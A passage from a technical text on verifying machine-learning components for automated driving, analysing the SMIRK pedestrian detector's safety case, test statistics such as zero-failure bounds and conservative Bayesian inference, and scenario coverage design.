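Keeping the test data secret, however, can make failures harder to fix. Ashmore and colleagues want verification results to be "comprehensible", meaning that a failure report should contain enough information for somebody to fix the cause. But the more the report reveals, the less useful the same data are in the next test. A reasonable compromise is for the testers to describe the kind of failure in words, keep the images to themselves, and test the next model on new examples of the same kind. The developers then know that ladders, for example, are a problem, but they have to solve it for ladders in general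 rather than for the images in the test.

### Activity 14: the argument from G5.1 down

In Activity 14 the team fills in an argument pattern for each ML safety requirement. For a requirement that it verifies by testing, the pattern looks like this:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G5.1 | The model satisfies the requirement | G5.2 and G5.3 |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Verification log |
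| G5.3 | The model satisfies the requirement on the test data | G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 |
| G5.5 | The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement | Test results |
| G5.6 | The test platform is similar enough to the platform in the vehicle | Evidence that the team has to supply |
| G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in its operating context | Verification log |

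The missing numbers belong to a parallel branch for formal proof. The team can use either branch or both but must justify the choice.

Much of the argument depends on G5.9, because a model can meet a numerical requirement on data that barely test what the number is for. The 2021 guidance mentions only briefly, in its explanation of G5.3, that the log should justify the test data. Paterson and colleagues give the point more prominence and refer to G5.9 by number. In their stop-sign example, part of the intent is that the detector should spot signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. If a detector found 95% of the signs in a test set with hardly any fog, G5.5 would be true but G5.9 would be false.

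Paterson and colleagues therefore want testers to look for difficult cases with "an adversarial mindset", for example by asking experts which combinations of conditions have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. G5.9 is also the hardest claim in the table to prove, because it depends on cases that nobody thought to include.

### How SMIRK's testers worked

For Borg and colleagues' safety case, Semcon led the development of the model, with support from the research institute RISE. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in the development. The testers were therefore independent of the developers, but they shared an interest in the outcome because all three organisations belonged to the same research project and published the safety case together.

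The verification data contain 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. The pedestrians are a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker. Cubes and pyramids are the objects that should not trigger braking. None of these pedestrians or shapes appears in the training data or the internal test data.

Only the figures and shapes are new, though. The scenery is as familiar as in the internal test, and every figure in all three data sets follows the same 616 scripted walks, so the test provides little evidence about new places or movements. SMIRK's argument includes its own version of G5.9, with the verification log as evidence. The log records who ran the tests, how the team kept the data separate and why it chose particular slices. It gives much less reason to think that three figures are enough to verify a requirement about every appearance.

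G5.6 is unusually easy to support for SMIRK, though it would be one of the harder claims to support for a real car. SMIRK exists only in the simulator that produced the test images, so its test and operational platforms are nearly the same.

### The results against the requirements

The rates below come from the 158,066 images within 80 m and the 92,592 within 50 m. The limit for runs of five images follows from the written requirement.

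| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m ("TP rate") | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The position errors were about the same as in the internal test, with a median of 1.0 cm and a maximum of 12.8 cm.

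On its own, the pedestrian detector did slightly better on the verification data than on the internal test data, although it had never trained on a child. This is good evidence that it did not simply memorise its three training figures. It again failed the requirement on false positives and needed the anomaly detector to pass.

On the internal test data, the anomaly detector rejected 20 pedestrians whom the pedestrian detector had found within 50 m. On the verification data it rejected 2,762, which raised the miss rate there about seventeenfold. The internal results gave no sign of this problem, and it is the best argument in SMIRK's safety case for testing on data that the developers have never used.

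Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. But its 2.3% result for runs of five images meets only the looser 3% limit in their results table and fails the requirement as written.

The "TP rate" is again a share of all images, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Recall was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the anomaly detector. The 99.4% "TP rate" that Borg and colleagues report for children isn't directly comparable with the 94.4% for the whole data set, because they divided by the number of images that show a child, which gives recall. Calculated like the 94.4%, it would be about 96.1%.

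### False positives that are real people

At long range, a box around a real pedestrian can easily fall below the IoU threshold of 0.5. At 80 m, one pixel of SMIRK's camera image covers about 9 cm, so a child 1.2 m tall and 35 cm wide is roughly 14 pixels high and 4 wide. If the detector draws a box of the right size two pixels too far to one side, the detected and true boxes overlap by 2 × 14 = 28 pixels and together cover 56 + 56 − 28 = 84. The IoU is 0.33, so the detection counts as a false positive. Yet it places the child about 18 cm from the true position, well within the 50 cm that SMIRK's requirements allow, and braking would be correct if the child were in the car's path.

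Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for the model's output and "ghost braking" for the car's behaviour. In their tables, as in the internal results, they also count a badly fitting box as a miss.

Within 80 m, nearly all the false boxes drawn by the detector alone were around cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues describe them as a roughly equal mix of pyramids and children, which fits the data set as a whole but not this range. At all distances, the detector drew 990 false boxes. The slices for the three human figures account for 534 of them, including 512 for the child, so the other 456 must have been around shapes. But 507 of the 512 boxes around the child were beyond 80 m, where the requirement doesn't apply.

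Subtraction also shows how often the detector mistakes shapes for pedestrians. The three figures account for all but 1,000 of the images, which leaves 500 per shape if the shapes are split equally. If all 456 boxes were around pyramids, as the description suggests, the detector mistook a pyramid for a pedestrian in about nine images out of ten. On the internal test data, the same subtraction gives 688 false boxes in 1,000 images of cones and spheres. That rate is far higher than the overall rate of one false pedestrian for every ten images without a person, which is lower because most of those images show an empty road.

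The anomaly detector rejected all of these cubes and pyramids, though this doesn't show that it would reject other shapes. The 23 false positives that remained within 80 m were all badly fitting boxes around real people, so the final figure of 0.015% includes no cases of ghost braking.

### What the slices show

The testers also calculated results for nine slices, which they chose partly for technical reasons, such as distance, and partly out of concern for fairness between groups of people. The percentages below are shares of the pedestrians in each slice, calculated from the published counts.

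| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| From 50 m to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 (0.1%) | 45 (0.1%) |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Partly outside the frame | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |
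| Male | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Female | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The detector's own misses at close range were probably all pedestrians partly outside the frame, since the close-range slice and the partly-out-of-frame slice each contain exactly 165 misses. Beyond 80 m, the detector missed 4,035 of 16,838 children but only about 10 of some 33,700 adults. Up to 507 of the missed children did have a bounding box, but it fitted badly.

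Borg and colleagues treat the long-range misses as outside the ODD, which is reasonable for most encounters. At 70 km/h, a car takes slightly more than four seconds to cover 80 m, so the radar normally triggers a camera check only at shorter distances. A child running towards the car is an exception, because at a combined speed of 85 km/h the gap closes by about 94 m in four seconds. The detector may then need several frames to find the child.

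The anomaly detector's misses were quite different. All 2,762 pedestrians it rejected were at close range, and none were between 50 m and 80 m. This fits what the developers had found earlier, when the autoencoder worked so badly on nearby objects that they switched it off below 10 m. The detector was also about twice as likely to reject a runner as a walker.

### Who bears the added misses

Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 (92%) were in the male slice, 203 in the child slice and 13 in the female slice. But each slice contains only one figure. The male slice is a construction worker, the female slice is a woman in business dress, and the child slice is a single boy. The result therefore shows that the anomaly detector often rejects the construction worker, and it can't be generalized to men and women.

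Borg and colleagues don't report a miss rate for the construction worker at close range, but their tables contain enough to estimate one:

1. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses in the whole data set and 2,762 within 50 m, so all of the worker's 2,546 added misses were within 50 m. (One table gives 2,972 misses within 50 m, but this appears to be a copy of the figure for 80 m. Two others give 2,927.)
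2. The detector alone had missed him at most 54 times, which brings his total to about 2,600.
3. The child's walks produced 30,731 images within 50 m, and the child is visible in 28,964 of them. The worker follows the same scripts, so his numbers should be nearly the same.
4. Dividing by all images, as Borg and colleagues do, gives 2,600 / 30,731, or about 8.5%. Dividing by the images that show him gives about 9%.

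Both estimates are above the 7% limit. The same calculation gives less than 1% for the child and about 0.3% for the woman. The estimate depends mainly on the assumption in step 3, and the number of images would have to be wrong by more than a fifth to bring the worker below the limit.

The 7% limit applies to the data set as a whole, and the component meets it there. But the average depends on how many images of each figure the testers included. At these miss rates, it would exceed 7% only if about four in five images showed the worker. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, which is hard to reconcile with the component missing the worker at about ten times the child's rate.

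Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice" and check that the component still meets its numerical requirements for them. Children have the most misses over all distances, but within 80 m, where the requirements apply, the component missed the child 294 times and the worker about 2,600 times. The testers had chosen slices for sex, age, speed and distance but none for clothing, so the worker's misses were counted under "male", where his good results at long range lowered the miss rate to 3.8%.

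The most likely explanation is his clothing. The autoencoder was trained only on people in casual or business clothes, and it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar person. It hardly ever rejected the woman in business clothes, who looks much more like the figures in the training data.

Counting images may understate the problem because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. The worker's images come from 616 walks of about 112 images each. The rejections could affect as few as two dozen walks or as many as a few hundred, depending on how concentrated they are. The simulated drives are somewhat reassuring because the worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and SMIRK braked in all of them.

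Removing the anomaly detector would let through the false pedestrians it now rejects. Accepting more misses in exchange for less ghost braking is defensible for SMIRK because the driver can still brake. It would be much harder to defend in a driverless car, especially if the missed pedestrians were mainly people who work on roads.

The developers could fix this by training the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing or by switching it off at a greater distance than 10 m. They had already compared cut-offs of 20 m and 30 m on the validation set. Either change would produce a new component, which would need new verification data. SMIRK's three data sets use all eight human figures that the team took from the simulator's catalogue, so somebody would first have to make new figures.

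## Statistical theory: what a number of passed tests can show

A repaired SMIRK component would need new verification data. The amount depends mainly on the failure rate the testers want to rule out. The usual formula for calculating it relies on assumptions about the tests that driving data rarely meet.

### A test without failures

Suppose a detector fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the testers reject every value of p that would have given the detector a chance of 5% or less of passing all n tests:

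(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

They take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 7% (SMIRK's limit on misses) | 42 |
| 0.1% (SMIRK's limit on false positives per image) | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
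| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One hundredth of that death rate | 27.5 billion miles |

The last two rows treat each mile as one test. The death rate is the 2013 figure for human drivers in the United States, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses as a benchmark.

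"95% confidence" means that a detector with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. A detector that is better than the limit can also fail to pass. With a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tests, passing requires 29,956 tests without a failure. A detector that fails on average once in 20,000 tests has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

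The formula holds under these assumptions:

- The testers draw the tests at random from the conditions in which the detector will work.
- Once p is known, the result of one test does not help to predict the result of another.
- The detector and the conditions stay the same during the test and afterwards.
- The testers judge every result correctly.
- They fix the number of tests in advance.

### When some tests fail

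If k tests fail, the testers look for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance. For small p, the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np. They therefore solve

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05

and need n = λ/p tests. For k = 0, this gives λ = 3.0, as before.

| Failures | λ | Tests needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 | Observed failures per 10,000 tests |
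|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,100 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 | 0.59 |

A team cannot simply move to the next row of this table whenever a test fails. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure and extends the run to 47,400. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with either no failures in 30,000 tests or one in 47,400, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again. A team that wants the option to extend has to write it into the plan and use stricter pass criteria at each step.

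A larger test also makes a good detector less likely to fail by chance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one. If the failure rate limit is 1 in 10,000, the true rate is half that, and the team accepts a 5% chance of each error, the formula gives about 315,000 tests, more than ten times the zero-failure figure. Wiesbrock's simpler formula, based on the width of a confidence interval, doesn't work for very reliable systems, because when no test fails, the interval has zero width and the formula requires no tests.

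### Why images are not independent tests

SMIRK's 202,712 verification images of pedestrians outnumber the 30,000 tests in the table, but they come from only 3 × 616 = 1,848 simulated walks. Consecutive images from a walk are nearly identical, so if the detector finds a woman in one image, it will almost certainly find her a tenth of a second later.

Borg and colleagues publish counts that show how strongly the pedestrian detector's misses cluster. The detector missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about three of the 152,395 runs of five images would have contained two or more misses, but 201 did.

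Software failures often cluster in this way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes inputs as following a path that can enter a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. For example, images of a pedestrian half outside the picture are in such a region until the pedestrian walks into view. Failures also cluster when the first one corrupts the software's internal state and makes later ones more likely. SMIRK's rule of never reconsidering a rejected object has a similar effect.

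The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what counts as one test. The last column gives the failure rate that the testers could have ruled out at 95% confidence if every test had passed.

| Unit | Number | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a pedestrian | 202,712 | 0.0015% |
| Walk | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| Human figure | 3 | 63% |

Which row of the table applies depends on the claim. For a claim about new walks by the same three figures, the number of walks is the best sample size to use, but it still overstates the evidence because the walks follow a fixed grid of speeds, angles and distances instead of a random sample, and each figure repeats the same 616 walks. For a claim about pedestrians of any appearance, the sample size is three. If the construction worker counts as a failure because the component missed him so often, the upper bound on the failure rate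 rises from 63% to 86%.

A common correction gives a result between those in the first two rows. If each walk has m images and errors in the same walk have correlation ρ, then N images give about as much information on the average error rate as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. SMIRK has about 110 images per walk, so its images are equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones if ρ = 0.1 and about 3,700 if ρ = 0.5.

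The evidence against ghost braking is weaker. The verification data contain only 40 crossings by simple shapes, 20 by a cube and 20 by a pyramid. The component passed all 40, but even if the crossings were independent, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 7% per crossing.

For a braking system, it is better to count the whole encounter as one test, from the moment the radar reports an object to the last moment at which braking would help. The component passes if it recognises the pedestrian in time. Salako and Muhammad (2026) go partway towards this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, where they count each decision of a car's safety monitor as one test instead of each camera or lidar sample. They warn that even successive decisions may be linked.

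### Hard cases or real proportions

The formulas also need a random sample of real conditions, whereas Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult cases. Wiesbrock, who works on obstacle detection for automatic trains, wants each kind of case to appear in the tests as often as it does in real use.

Wiesbrock's example is a system that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so its true accuracy there is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%. Both testers worked carefully, but the first would accept the system by a wide margin and the second would reject it.

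Either tester could have found the right answer by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares, but with less precision. The first tester had only 100 dogs, so the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 animals in the right proportions. The 1,000 images therefore give about the same precision as 335 images in the right proportions.

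The same method lets a team test hard cases heavily and still estimate the failure rate on the road. In an invented example, 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog at dusk. A team tests 5,000 of these encounters and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the detector fails in 100 of the first group and 1 of the second. The raw failure rate is 1.01%. Weighting each group by its share of real encounters gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.04%.

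The hard cases give a good estimate of the failure rate in fog. Testing 10,000 encounters in real proportions would give a poor one, because only about 100 would be foggy, with perhaps two failures. But the hard cases do little to support a low overall rate. Ordinary encounters make up 99% of driving, and one failure in 5,000 of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.095%.

Reweighting also requires at least some tests in every condition that matters, because no weight can make up for missing data. The failure rate must be roughly constant within each group. Wiesbrock therefore recommends dividing the groups until this is likely, but admits that testers can hardly do so systematically with realistic resources.

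SMIRK shows both difficulties. Borg and colleagues list the shares of children, men and women in Sweden's population, in its pedestrian accidents and in its fatal pedestrian accidents. Men aged 20 or over make up 39% of the population, 31% of the accidents and 57% of the fatal ones. Weighting the estimated miss rates within 50 m for the three pedestrian figures used in verification by these shares gives an overall miss rate of about 3% to 5%, depending on the mix. But "in proportion to real use" could mean any of these mixes or none of them, since the best mix would be that of the people who actually cross in front of cars. All three calculations also treat every man as a construction worker, the only man in the data.

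The simplest solution is to keep two test sets. One is a random sample from real use, which the testers use to estimate failure rates. The other contains difficult cases, which they use to find weaknesses, with separate limits for each kind of case. A detector that meets its overall limit on the difficult set probably does better on the road, but only if the testers have correctly guessed which cases are difficult.

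Wiesbrock also imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 light-skinned person in 10 billion and 1 dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the second group faces twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock therefore wants separate proof for each group. At this limit, that would require about 300 million tests per group without a failure. For a group that makes up a tenth of pedestrians, a random sample would have to contain about 3 billion tests to include that many.

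### Very low failure rates

These numbers are the basis for a long-standing argument that testing alone cannot prove a system extremely safe. Butler and Finelli made it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If flight-control software may fail at most once in a billion hours, the zero-failure formula requires about 3 billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years for one copy running continuously.

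Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. If an assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about a system and it then runs for t hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is about t / (t + s). Applied to miles, the formula gives a chance of about one half that 275 million miles without a death will be followed by another 275 million without one, and a chance of about 1% for another 27.5 billion. With so little prior knowledge, a good record supports predictions only over a similar distance.

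Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to autonomous vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and the 275 million miles is their figure. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, they arrived at about 5 billion miles. *TIGARS*, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, quotes their conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report the project's work.)

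That conclusion applies to proof before release. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles. A commercial fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 55,000 miles a year, would need only one year, but the public would be exposed to the risk during that time. The argument is also weaker for a single component. Testing can feasibly check a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, but it is still difficult to find 30,000 encounters that are independent and representative.

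### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test has few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

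Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state much less than a full prior distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a very small floor that the rate cannot be below. Many prior distributions fit these two statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, so every other prior that fits gives at least that much confidence.

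For a test with no failures, the worst case has two points. It puts the whole probability θ exactly at the goal ε, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 1 − θ just above the claimed limit p, where the system is unacceptable but most likely to have passed. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, for small rates,

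n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to one hundredth of it. With θ = 90%, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With θ = 10%, the assessor needs 476 million. The two methods give the same answer when θ is about one half. For a detector with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, θ = 90% reduces the number of tests from about 30,000 to 8,300.

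*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this method and notes that high prior confidence could bring the amount of testing down to a feasible level. But most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. An assessor with θ = 90% already has at least 90% confidence in the claim, and the 69 million miles raise that to 95%. With θ = 95%, the formula requires no driving. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the floor is the only belief the assessor has stated about rates below ε.

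A safety case therefore has to justify θ as carefully as it justifies the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, since engineers can verify those by conventional methods. They also mention simulation and the record of similar systems. Such evidence is harder to find for a pedestrian detector on its own. The assessor must also avoid counting any evidence twice, so if SMIRK's verification results help to set θ, they cannot also serve as the test.

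The method keeps most of the earlier assumptions, including independent tests, representative conditions and an unchanged system. It does not require a full prior, but whatever prior information it uses must still be sound.

### After a failure, a change or a long run of luck

Under conservative inference, a single failure greatly increases the number of miles required. For a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with θ = 90% and the same goal as before, the formula gives about 190 million miles if there are no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion, about twenty times as many. The standard bound rises only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion.

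This is because the worst-case prior now puts the 90% at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. If the car were that safe, even one death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the car is safe. The result therefore depends on the floor, which hardly matters when there are no failures. With a floor a thousand times higher, the same calculation gives about 2.2 billion miles.

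The type of failure can matter even more. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the assessor sets a lower bound only on the two error rates combined, a good monitor might never make one of the two errors. A single error of that type would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later success could restore it. With a separate lower bound for each error rate, confidence can recover, but slowly. In their example, recovering from a failure after about 900 billion successes takes some 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as in an analysis that ignores the type of error. An analysis meant to be cautious can therefore be too optimistic if the logs don't record which type of failure occurred.

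Tests passed before a model is retrained can't be counted in the zero-failure formula for the new model, because retraining can introduce new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies computer traffic as clean or as an attack. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 items that it had classified correctly before, and these made up nearly half of its remaining errors.

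Conservative inference can give a new version of a car partial credit for an earlier version's miles. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above about the human death rate. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than A needed. The assessor had strong evidence about A's design but has only a comparison for B, and a 20% doubt about that comparison is larger than the 5% doubt that the claim allows. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

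If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, passing more tests can reduce confidence in the safety claim. Salako and Muhammad allow for a small chance that successes and failures come in long runs. In their model, as the car completes more tests without a failure, confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao find similar behaviour and conclude that some tests are futile unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one.

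A detector that fails only in fog can pass any number of tests on clear days. As a perfect record grows longer, it becomes more plausible that the testers have stayed in easy conditions, and more tests of the same kind cannot show whether they have.

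## Test design: covering the operating conditions

A team can avoid testing only in easy conditions by listing the conditions first and then choosing tests to match. The list starts from the ODD, which usually describes conditions in broad terms such as "rural roads" or "clear daytime weather". To turn these into a test set, the team has to:

1. name the dimensions that vary, such as distance, light and clothing;
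2. divide each dimension into classes;
3. exclude combinations that cannot occur;
4. choose which of the remaining combinations to test;
5. state when testing stops.

### From operating conditions to tests

A checklist makes the team less likely to forget a dimension. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses the six layers of the German research project PEGASUS: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. It combines these with 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or turning left across traffic, because an ODD defines where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. Each pairing gives a family of scenarios, such as lane changes in rain. A pedestrian detector needs a more detailed list of what people look like, including clothing, posture and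 how much of the body is visible.

An equivalence class is a range of values that the testers expect the component to handle in the same way, so one value can represent the rest. In ordinary software, the code often justifies this grouping. If a program only checks whether the speed is above 50, 20 and 30 take the same path through it. A trained network has no such branch for "child" or "30 m", so its classes are the testers' guess about which differences matter.

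Exclusions are safe only for impossible combinations, such as a pedestrian who is both standing still and running. Wiesbrock handles unlikely combinations, such as skiers in hot, dry regions, through probabilities, so they can stay in the model with a small weight.

Usually there are still too many combinations to test them all. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values of any two parameters appears in at least one test. Suppose the parameters are light (day or dusk), person (adult or child) and motion (standing or walking). There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

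| Test | Light | Person | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Adult | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Child | Walking |
| 3 | Dusk | Adult | Walking |
| 4 | Dusk | Child | Standing |

The four tests would reveal the fault if the detector always missed children at dusk, but not if it missed them at dusk only when they were walking.

There is good evidence that testing small combinations of conditions finds most faults in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that most failures in the programs they examined needed only one or two particular conditions, and none needed more than six. It is unclear how far this applies to a neural network, where a failure can depend on the whole image.

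Pairwise coverage also gives the team a definite stopping point, but it provides little evidence about failure rates. By the zero-failure formula, one passed test rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians for each of 30 combinations of figure and walking direction, a team would need 42 independent passes per combination, or 1,260 in total. The team therefore has to state in its test plan how many times to repeat each combination and what it will do when a test fails.

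### Boundaries and observed failures

Testers usually add tests at the edges of each class, because behaviour often changes there. SMIRK has several such edges. The camera check starts when the time to collision falls below four seconds, the anomaly detector is off for objects closer than 10 m, and the ODD ends at 70 km/h for the car and 15 km/h for the pedestrian. Tests just above and below each value would show whether the system changes behaviour where it should.

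Testing only at the boundaries of the operating conditions can miss failures elsewhere. For example, Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested an automated shunting locomotive with cubes of different sizes on a simulated track. The smallest had edges of 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object that the locomotive must recognise, so it was the obvious boundary test. The system detected the small cubes, became unreliable at about 2 m and missed the 2.5 m and 3 m cubes on its own track. The fault was in the default settings of the algorithm that groups lidar points into objects. This algorithm is not a trained network, but a team testing a network could just as easily assume that large objects are simple to detect.

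When a test fails, the team has to find out how far the failure extends. It can change one parameter at a time until the test passes, then repeatedly halve the interval between the nearest passing and failing values. For the cubes, that interval runs from about 2 m to 2.5 m, and four more tests would narrow it to about 3 cm. If detection is intermittent, as it was here, each size needs several runs. The method finds one edge of the failure region but does not show whether other failure regions exist. Like other deliberately hard cases, these extra tests do not belong in an estimate of the overall failure rate.

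### SMIRK's driving scenarios

Each figure's 616 walks in SMIRK's verification images form a full grid: 560 cross the road, from both sides at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, and 56 run parallel to it. For the tests in which the car drives, Borg and colleagues used a smaller design with six parameters:

| Parameter | Classes |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting point | 5 m to the left, centre of the road, 5 m to the right |
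| Distance from the car | under 25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m |
| Appearance | woman in casual clothes, woman in business dress, man in business casual, man in business dress, child, male construction worker |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s |
| Direction | towards the car, diagonally towards, across, diagonally away, away |
| Car's speed | under 10 m/s, 10–15 m/s, 15–20 m/s |

These classes allow 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 scenarios. Simple shapes have four appearances and no choice of direction, giving 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, which the team reduced to 13 scenarios. Where a class is a range, the team picked values that would lead to a collision if SMIRK did not brake. The team then ran a second version of all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value.

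The random changes add some variety but leave large gaps between the classes. The pedestrian speeds of 1 and 3 m/s become 0.9–1.1 and 2.7–3.3 m/s, so no scenario includes an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 m/s or a speed near the ODD's upper limit of 15 km/h (about 4.2 m/s). A pedestrian in the centre of the road has an offset of zero, so a ten per cent change leaves them exactly in the centre. The class "under 25 m" includes the 10 m point at which the anomaly detector switches off, so it groups together distances at which SMIRK works differently.

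### Counting SMIRK's pairs

Borg and colleagues state that the 25 scenarios provide complete pairwise coverage. That is impossible for the classes as listed. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list of scenarios has the following distribution:

| Figure | Towards | Diagonally towards | Across | Diagonally away | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
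| Woman, casual | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, business casual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Man, business | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction worker | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scenarios cover 21 of the 30 pairs. Across all six parameters there are 216 pairs, of which the list covers about 180.

Excluded combinations could in principle explain the difference. Borg and colleagues describe no exclusions in the design, but the list looks filtered. Every pedestrian who stands still or walks straight along the road starts in the centre, presumably because someone doing either 5 m to the side would never be in the car's path. This explains six of the missing pairs but none of the nine in the table, because any figure could start in the centre and walk straight towards or away from the car.

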